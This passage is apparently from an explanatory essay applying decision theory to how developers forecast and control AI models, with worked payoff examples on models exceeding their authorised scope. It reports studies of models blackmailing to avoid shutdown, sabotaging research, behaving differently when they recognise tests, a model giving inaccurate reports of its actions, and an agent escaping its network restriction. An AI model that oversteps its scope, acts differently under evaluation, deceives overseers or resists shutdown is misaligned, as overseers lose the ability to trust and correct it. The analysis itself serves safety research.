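The result also requires all the copies to randomise independently and the agent to take seriously that it might be one of them. Twins in a prisoner's dilemma might reason identically but wear shoes of different colours. If one looks at her shoes and concludes that she can't be the other, she no longer has this reason to cooperate, although their choices are as closely linked as before.

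### When exclusion is justified

A forecaster can safely rule out an unratifiable policy if the agent will reconsider when it acts, knows what forecast others have made, and judges its actions only by their effects with that forecast held fixed. The agent must also be sure that it isn't part of the forecast, and must face no penalty for departing from the policy that is large enough to cancel the gain. If any of these conditions fails, the agent may keep to the policy. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, for example, someone who has hired a hitman to kill him if he doesn't drink the toxin will drink it, so a forecaster who ruled that out would be wrong. If no option is ratifiable, the forecaster can't rule them all out, because the agent will still do something.

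Advising an agent against an unratifiable policy is sound if the agent couldn't carry the policy out, as with an ordinary person facing the billionaire's contract, or if adopting it wouldn't affect the fact that the agent hopes to change, as in the Smoking Lesion. But when others will respond to the policy and the agent can bind itself before they do, excluding the best policy leaves the agent with only the next best payoff. Even where exclusion is right, the agent has to rank the remaining policies, or it may open box C.

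## What does the test show about AI systems forecast by developers and evaluators?

Developers regularly examine AI systems before letting them act, much as the imaginary scanner in Kavka's puzzle examines a person's brain, and what they find affects what they let the systems do. Most of these systems are now language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word and are then trained further to act as assistants. Many also work as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. According to Aryal and colleagues, settings where people, institutions and other AI systems anticipate an agent's behaviour are crucial to AI safety.

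### How developers forecast a model

Developers and evaluators can forecast a model's behaviour by running it repeatedly on test cases. A language model usually picks its words by a random draw, so they can use the runs to estimate how likely a behaviour is, but not to tell what the model will do on a particular later occasion. The runs can also miss rare behaviour. If a model oversteps its instructions in 1% of runs, there is about a 5% chance that 300 runs will include no overstepping.

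A developer who has the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can calculate the probabilities of each possible next word instead of estimating them, because the weights and the input together determine them. A developer who also controls the seed, the number that starts the program's random draws, can run the calculation in advance and learn the model's next action. Randomising then gives the model no protection, as in Death in Damascus. The developer can still forecast only for inputs they have thought to try.

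Developers can also publish how they expect a model to behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models on documents about a "constitution", which sets out the character and principles it wants them to have. A published expectation is partly a forecast and partly a request. It doesn't reveal probabilities or actions, but publishing it may help make it true if the model learns from it.

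A developer may then respond to the forecast by withholding a model that did badly in tests, or by limiting its access to files, tools and the internet. Both responses change the consequences of the model's actions, as Death does by choosing a city. The developer may also train the model further, which changes the policy itself, as if Death could alter the man's habits.

### A model with an authorised scope

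An example with invented numbers shows what the ratifiability test adds. A model works on tasks that each have an authorised scope, such as the files it may change. It stays within scope with probability *s*. The developer forecasts this probability correctly and gives the model broad access with the same probability, by a separate random draw. The model's payoffs are:

| | Broad access | Restricted access |
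|---|---|---|
| Stays in scope | 10 | 4 |
| Exceeds scope | 12 | 5 |

Staying in scope is worth 10*s* + 4(1 − *s*), or 4 + 6*s*. Exceeding it is worth 12*s* + 5(1 − *s*), or 5 + 7*s*. The policy as a whole averages 5 + 6*s* − *s*².

| Probability of staying in scope | Value of staying | Value of exceeding | Average earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 8.5 | 7.75 |
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 10 |

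Exceeding scope always earns 1 + *s* more than staying in scope, so the only ratifiable policy is to exceed it every time, which earns 5. The optimal policy is to always stay in scope, which earns 10. This is Newcomb's problem again, except that the gain from exceeding scope grows with trust, from 1 for a model the developer never trusts to 2 for one it fully trusts.

Suppose exceeding scope also reduces the model's utility by *k*. The reduction might come from a penalty when someone discovers the overstep, or from the model's own preference not to act without permission. Exceeding scope is then better than staying in scope by 1 + *s* − *k*. When *k* is below 1, this is positive for every *s*, so the ratifiable policy is still to exceed scope every time. When *k* is above 2, it is always negative, so the model always stays in scope. When *k* is between 1 and 2, the only ratifiable policy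 is the one with *s* = *k* − 1, where the two actions are equally good.

| Cost *k* | Ratifiable *s* | Average earned | Oversteps with broad access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0% of tasks |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 7 | 25% |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 8.8 | 16% |
| 2 or more | 1 | 10 | 0% |

A correct forecast therefore does not sustain compliance by itself, even though the model would earn twice as much if it always complied. Something has to make overstepping unattractive when the model has the chance to do it. A deterrent too weak to do this fully may leave the developer worse off than no deterrent. With a deterrent of *k* = 1.5, the model oversteps half as often as with none, but in a quarter of tasks it now oversteps with broad access, because the developer has begun to trust it.

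Developers don't usually grant access by lottery, so suppose the developer instead gives broad access only if *s* is at least 0.9. With *k* at 1.5, a model with broad access does better by exceeding scope and a model without it does better by staying in scope, so no policy is ratifiable. There was also no ratifiable policy in the case where Death changed cities at a threshold. A model gets the highest average, 10.05, by staying in scope exactly 90% of the time, the minimum for broad access.

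*Pseudo-visibility* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2021) proposes using the same kind of penalty to train computer game characters that can see a certain player but usually act as if they can't. During training, the environment runs the character's policy a second time to find out what it would have done if the player had been invisible, and subtracts a fixed penalty if it acted differently. A guard trained in this way should ignore the player until he gets so close to the treasure that losing it would be worse than the penalty. The paper offers definitions and proofs, not experiments, but its guard, like the model, complies only while it loses less by complying than it would from the penalty.

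### When the evaluator can run the model first

In the scope example, the developer knows only the model's probabilities. An evaluator who can run the model and see the action it is about to take has an advantage over that developer. Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied games with this kind of simulation in 2023. A small game, again with invented numbers, shows what simulation can change.

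The model has the payoffs above, with *k* set to 0. The evaluator gains 1 if it gives broad access to a model that stays in scope, loses 1 if it gives broad access to a model that exceeds scope, and gets 0 if it restricts access. It can also run the model first, which lowers its payoff by 0.1, and give broad access only if the model stays in scope.

If the evaluator can't simulate, the model exceeds scope whatever access it has, so the evaluator restricts access. The model gets 5 and the evaluator gets 0. If simulation is possible, the evaluator won't simply use it every time. A model that expected to face a check every time would always stay in scope, so the evaluator could save the cost by not checking, and the model would then do better by exceeding scope. But there is a Nash equilibrium in which the model stays in scope 90% of the time, and the evaluator checks two times in seven and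 otherwise gives broad access unchecked:

- Giving access unchecked earns the evaluator 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. Checking also earns 0.8, since the evaluator gains 1 in 90% of cases and always pays 0.1.
- Staying in scope earns the model 10. Exceeding it earns 5 if there is a check and 12 if there isn't, which also averages 10.

The model and the evaluator both do better than they could without simulation. If each check reduced the evaluator's payoff by only 0.01, the model would stay in scope 99% of the time, although the evaluator would still check two times in seven. But the earlier outcome, in which the model always exceeds scope and the evaluator always restricts access, is still an equilibrium, so simulation does not guarantee the better one.

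The improvement depends on seeing the action itself. If the check used a fresh random draw, its result would not show what the model was about to do. An evaluator who already knew that the model stays in scope 90% of the time would learn nothing from it and would waste 0.1. Fresh runs are useful to an evaluator who does not yet know the model's probabilities, as is usual when testing a new model.

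The model must also be unable to tell a check from real use. If it can tell them apart, its policy may set different probabilities of staying in scope in tests and in deployment, and only its behaviour in tests affects its access. The forecast then gives even an agent that compares whole policies no reason to stay in scope once deployed. The agent would earn 12 by complying only in tests and 10 by complying everywhere, so complying everywhere would be better only if the cost *k* were above 2.

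A model that is unsure whether it is in a test has a reason to comply even under causal decision theory (CDT), like the agents who thought they might be the forecaster's simulation. Suppose the evaluator always checks and the model's policy is to stay in scope. Overstepping in the check would reduce the deployed model's payoff by 6, because the deployed model would lose broad access. Overstepping in deployment would increase that payoff by 2. If the model values the deployed model's payoff, it has no reason to depart from its policy as long as it assigns a probability of at least 1/4 to being in the check.

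### Agents that work for an overseer's score

During training, a model may not receive a task's payoffs directly, but instead a score from an overseer, which can be a person or another program. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asks which decision theory such an agent will appear to follow. The agent picks the action it expects to score best, and the overseer scores the action by estimating how much good it did. This involves two decision theories, one in how the agent chooses and one in how the overseer estimates.

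The answer depends on what the overseer sees before giving the score. Suppose first that, in a Newcomb's problem with a forecaster who is right 90% of the time, the overseer sees how much money the agent ended up with and scores it accordingly. The overseer's views about decision theory then don't affect the score, because the overseer has nothing left to estimate. As usual, an agent that follows CDT takes both boxes and an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) takes one.

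Now suppose the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. If the overseer estimates the winnings as EDT does, it scores one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. The agent's action directly causes the score, so CDT and EDT agents both take one box. If the overseer estimates the winnings as CDT does, two-boxing scores $1,000 more, and both kinds of agent take two boxes. Oesterheld proves that, in general, the overseer's decision theory governs the agent's behaviour if the score depends only on the action, and the agent's own decision theory governs it if the score depends only on the observed outcome.

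Once the agent has acted, an overseer who believes in CDT agrees that a one-boxer is probably richer, so the most accurate score favours one-boxing. Giving that score trains the agent to make what she considers the wrong choice, so she has to give a less accurate score to get the choice she wants.

The same distinction applies to the authorised scope, if the payoffs there also measure what the overseer values and the forecast is always right. An overseer who sees only the action and reasons by EDT would score staying in scope at 10 and exceeding it at 5, so the agent would comply with no extra cost *k*. An overseer who reasons by CDT would score exceeding scope 1 to 2 points higher than staying in it. Oesterheld concludes that developers who want the overseer to settle such questions should have it score actions before it sees any results. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow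 learning.

His proof covers a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world and leaves out how the agent learns. Kutasov and colleagues report that AI companies have greatly expanded training that rewards outcomes. If Oesterheld's result carries over, how a model reasons about forecasts will matter more as this training grows.

### How well do tests predict behaviour elsewhere?

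In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies sometimes behaved badly when they faced fictional dilemmas. In one test, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues later used three such tests to study which kinds of training make a model behave better. The tests gave a model the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Most of the experiments started from Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the models underlying them.

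They first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a dilemma much like those in the tests and did not misbehave. They then tried examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons. Finally, they tried a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. Text length is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Added training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
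|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, but more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two models have nearly the same test score, but the one trained on advice had the best overall result on a broader automated assessment that neither set of examples resembled. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on that assessment. Models that Anthropic released showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

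Training a model on the test raises *s* in the test cases without raising it by the same amount elsewhere, so the test score becomes a worse forecast. Kutasov and colleagues call this training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without much reducing it. They compare the results with another set of tests, run by the company that makes the models, which can't show directly how the models behave for customers. They also say that Opus 4.5's score of zero in the original tests does not guarantee that it is safe.

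A model might behave differently in a test than in real use because it recognises the test. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have recognised it from published descriptions. A model might still notice that a scenario looks artificial, but this need not make it behave better. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in such stories often do. If so, the same model might misbehave less in an ordinary office than in the test.

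A model can also behave differently between settings without recognising which setting it is in. Anthropic's harmlessness training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use, and it did not carry over well to tasks where the model acted as an agent. Adding tool descriptions to those conversations improved the model's test results faster, even though it never needed the tools.

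### A forecast that stopped a release

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. The model was meant to handle complex tasks with less human help in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes failed to report its actions accurately. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

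The decision resembles the threshold version of the scope example. OpenAI forecast the model's behaviour from tests, compared the forecast with a standard and withheld access. But the public findings are qualitative, so they can't supply a value for *s*, and they don't indicate that the model was responding to the prospect of release. Digital Trends suggests a simpler explanation in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The model had become less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's word for stopping before a task is finished, and Jain said it was hard to balance persistence against staying in scope. Training that rewards finishing the task also rewards overstepping whenever the authorised route is blocked.

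Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra also means that nobody will find out whether OpenAI correctly predicted how the model would behave if released. If the tests had been falsely reassuring and OpenAI had released the model, its users would probably have discovered the mistake. A developer that checks its forecasts only against models it has released will therefore learn more about its false reassurances than about its false alarms. Boeken and colleagues found a similar problem with forecasts about actions that nobody takes.

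The forecast will also affect later models. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI plans to look for the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model, and that this work could shape future versions of GPT-6. From then on, the tests will help determine the behaviour they measure. The risk that Kutasov and colleagues describe arises if the new training stays close to the test cases.

Another incident that month shows that a model's access can depend on behaviour other than its own. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training without internet access got past the restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models generally,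 although the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. When a developer responds to a whole group of models in this way, each model's access depends less on its own policy. In the scope example, this weakens the assumption that always complying would earn the model 10.

### Does a model know its own policy?

An agent has to know its own policy to apply the ratifiability test to itself. Alexander and Pedersen wrote in 2021 that, as far as they knew, no leading reinforcement-learning agent was built to work out what it would have done in a different situation. They proposed adding a wrapper around the agent's program. Before the agent acts, the wrapper works out which action the agent would take if the player were invisible, and adds that action to what the agent sees. The agent can then learn that taking a different action brings a penalty. The wrapper predicts the agent's action only for this one situation,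 and the programmer has to supply it.

Language models can describe themselves without such a device, but their descriptions may not match their behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution, then asked the models the same questions about what Claude thinks and about what "you" think. The answers differed, and a difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers take this as a sign that the model has not fully identified itself with the character in the documents. GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate reports are a different kind of failure, since they concerned actions it had already taken.

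Some evidence suggests that models' self-descriptions and behaviour are connected. Among the experimental models that Kutasov and colleagues trained, those that recalled the constitution better also answered open-ended questions about values better and blackmailed people less often. But the models had trained on different amounts of text about the constitution, and that training could have improved recall and behaviour separately. The test also requires a model to predict whether it will follow a policy in a new situation, which a model that can recite the policy may still be unable to do.

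### When published expectations become training data

A language model learns about AI systems from what people have written about them, including science fiction and research on how AI might go wrong. If the model then behaves as that text leads it to expect an AI to behave, a forecast can come true because the model has read it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and about 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in what their training text contained about AI. For two of them, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI in a high-stakes situation chose either a harmful action or a good one.

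They then gave the models 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered an AI assistant two actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning that it went against what the AI's developers or users would want. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
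|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even on questions without matching documents, while the harmful ones had a small effect limited to questions with matching documents. Tice and colleagues then trained all the models to follow instructions and behave safely, as developers normally do before release. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples still chose the misaligned action only 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model with harmful examples now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so the pessimistic forecast was not self-fulfilling after this training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later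 training to target.

A forecast can also influence behaviour without being a fixed-point forecast. A model trained on documents in which AI systems always behaved well made misaligned choices 9% of the time, and one trained on documents in which they always behaved badly did so 51% of the time. Both forecasts pulled behaviour towards what they predicted, but neither was correct. If the rate of misaligned choices rose linearly with the share of documents showing bad behaviour, the correct forecast would be about 15.5%. Linearity is only an assumption, and the figures come from models with no further training.

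The timing of such text in training matters, but researchers disagree about how. Tice and colleagues found that adding the good examples only in the last 1% of the initial training worked almost as well as adding them throughout, with misaligned choice rates of 15.2% and 13.2%, respectively, after safety training. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a much bigger difference. They inserted short first-person comments, written in the voice of an AI with the desired values, into about 10% of the documents in a model's initial training. Adding the comments from the start improved the model's choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, while adding them only near the end did not. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a small model to 19 in a larger one with more training. Late addition was enough to help the model resist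 users who try to trick it into helping with harmful requests.

The two groups used different kinds of text and different tests, which may explain the disagreement. Both trained models far smaller than the ones companies now release and relied heavily on multiple-choice questions. Tice and colleagues point out that their questions measure a tendency, not whether a model would carry out a harmful plan. They also found that the good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more generally.

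Evidence from larger models supports this. Kutasov and colleagues reduced a model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Social Priors* (2026) applies the method to what models believe about their users, and finds that descriptions of AI users in training documents shape how models trust and cooperate. A model can therefore acquire its forecast of other people in the same way as its expectations about AI.

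In the scope example, the forecast affects the model only by changing its access, which gives the model a reason to depart from what the developer predicted. Training on a published expectation changes the policy directly rather than through incentives, and a policy that matches the expectation may still be unratifiable. But the training could also change what the model values. If it makes the model care about acting with permission, it raises *k*, and compliance becomes ratifiable once *k* reaches 2.

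### If models do not maximise expected utility

All these calculations assume an agent with stable preferences that picks the action worth most to it. Current language models probably don't fit that description. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often in a test about sabotaging research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Tice and colleagues asked every question in eight formats, varying the wording and the order of the answers, because these details can affect a model's choices. Minder and colleagues work from the view that a language model learns to imitate many characters, and that later training builds the assistant from pieces of them. If that is right, a model may have no single set of payoffs to put in the table.

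Models sometimes reason about means and ends. In the blackmail test, those that chose blackmail often argued that shutdown would prevent them from achieving their assigned goal. After training on advice to users, a model considered the same argument but rejected blackmail because it would violate privacy and manipulate someone through threats. The model behaved as if it had a high *k* that came from its values. However, a model's written explanation does not prove what caused its choice. Behaviour that changes when a name changes is also not evidence of stable values.

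If the objection is right, the exact predictions fail, and there is no reason to expect a real model to stay in scope with probability *k* − 1. Even if complying is unratifiable, an evaluator can't conclude that a model will exceed its scope, since the model may comply out of habit without comparing the two actions.

The analysis of training still applies even if the model has no goals, because the numbers in the table can stand for rewards that a developer gives instead of things the model wants. If the developer keeps training the model on tasks and sets its access by the latest forecast, a value-based learner that keeps exploring can settle only on a ratifiable policy, which here means exceeding scope. The theorem behind this result does not cover the policy-gradient methods that developers often use to train language models, but the usual way of calculating the gradient has the same tendency.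 It holds access fixed, so the calculated rate at which reward changes with *s* is (4 + 6*s*) − (5 + 7*s*), or −1 − *s*. Because this rate is negative, the model is trained to comply less. Including the developer's response would give a positive rate, 6 − 2*s*, and would train the model to comply more.

A developer can therefore use the test on its own training process without deciding whether the model is rational. It can check whether overstepping once would earn the model more reward while its access stayed the same. If so, a model that complies today does so because of habits or values that further training will tend to wear away, so the developer needs to repeat its forecast after each round.
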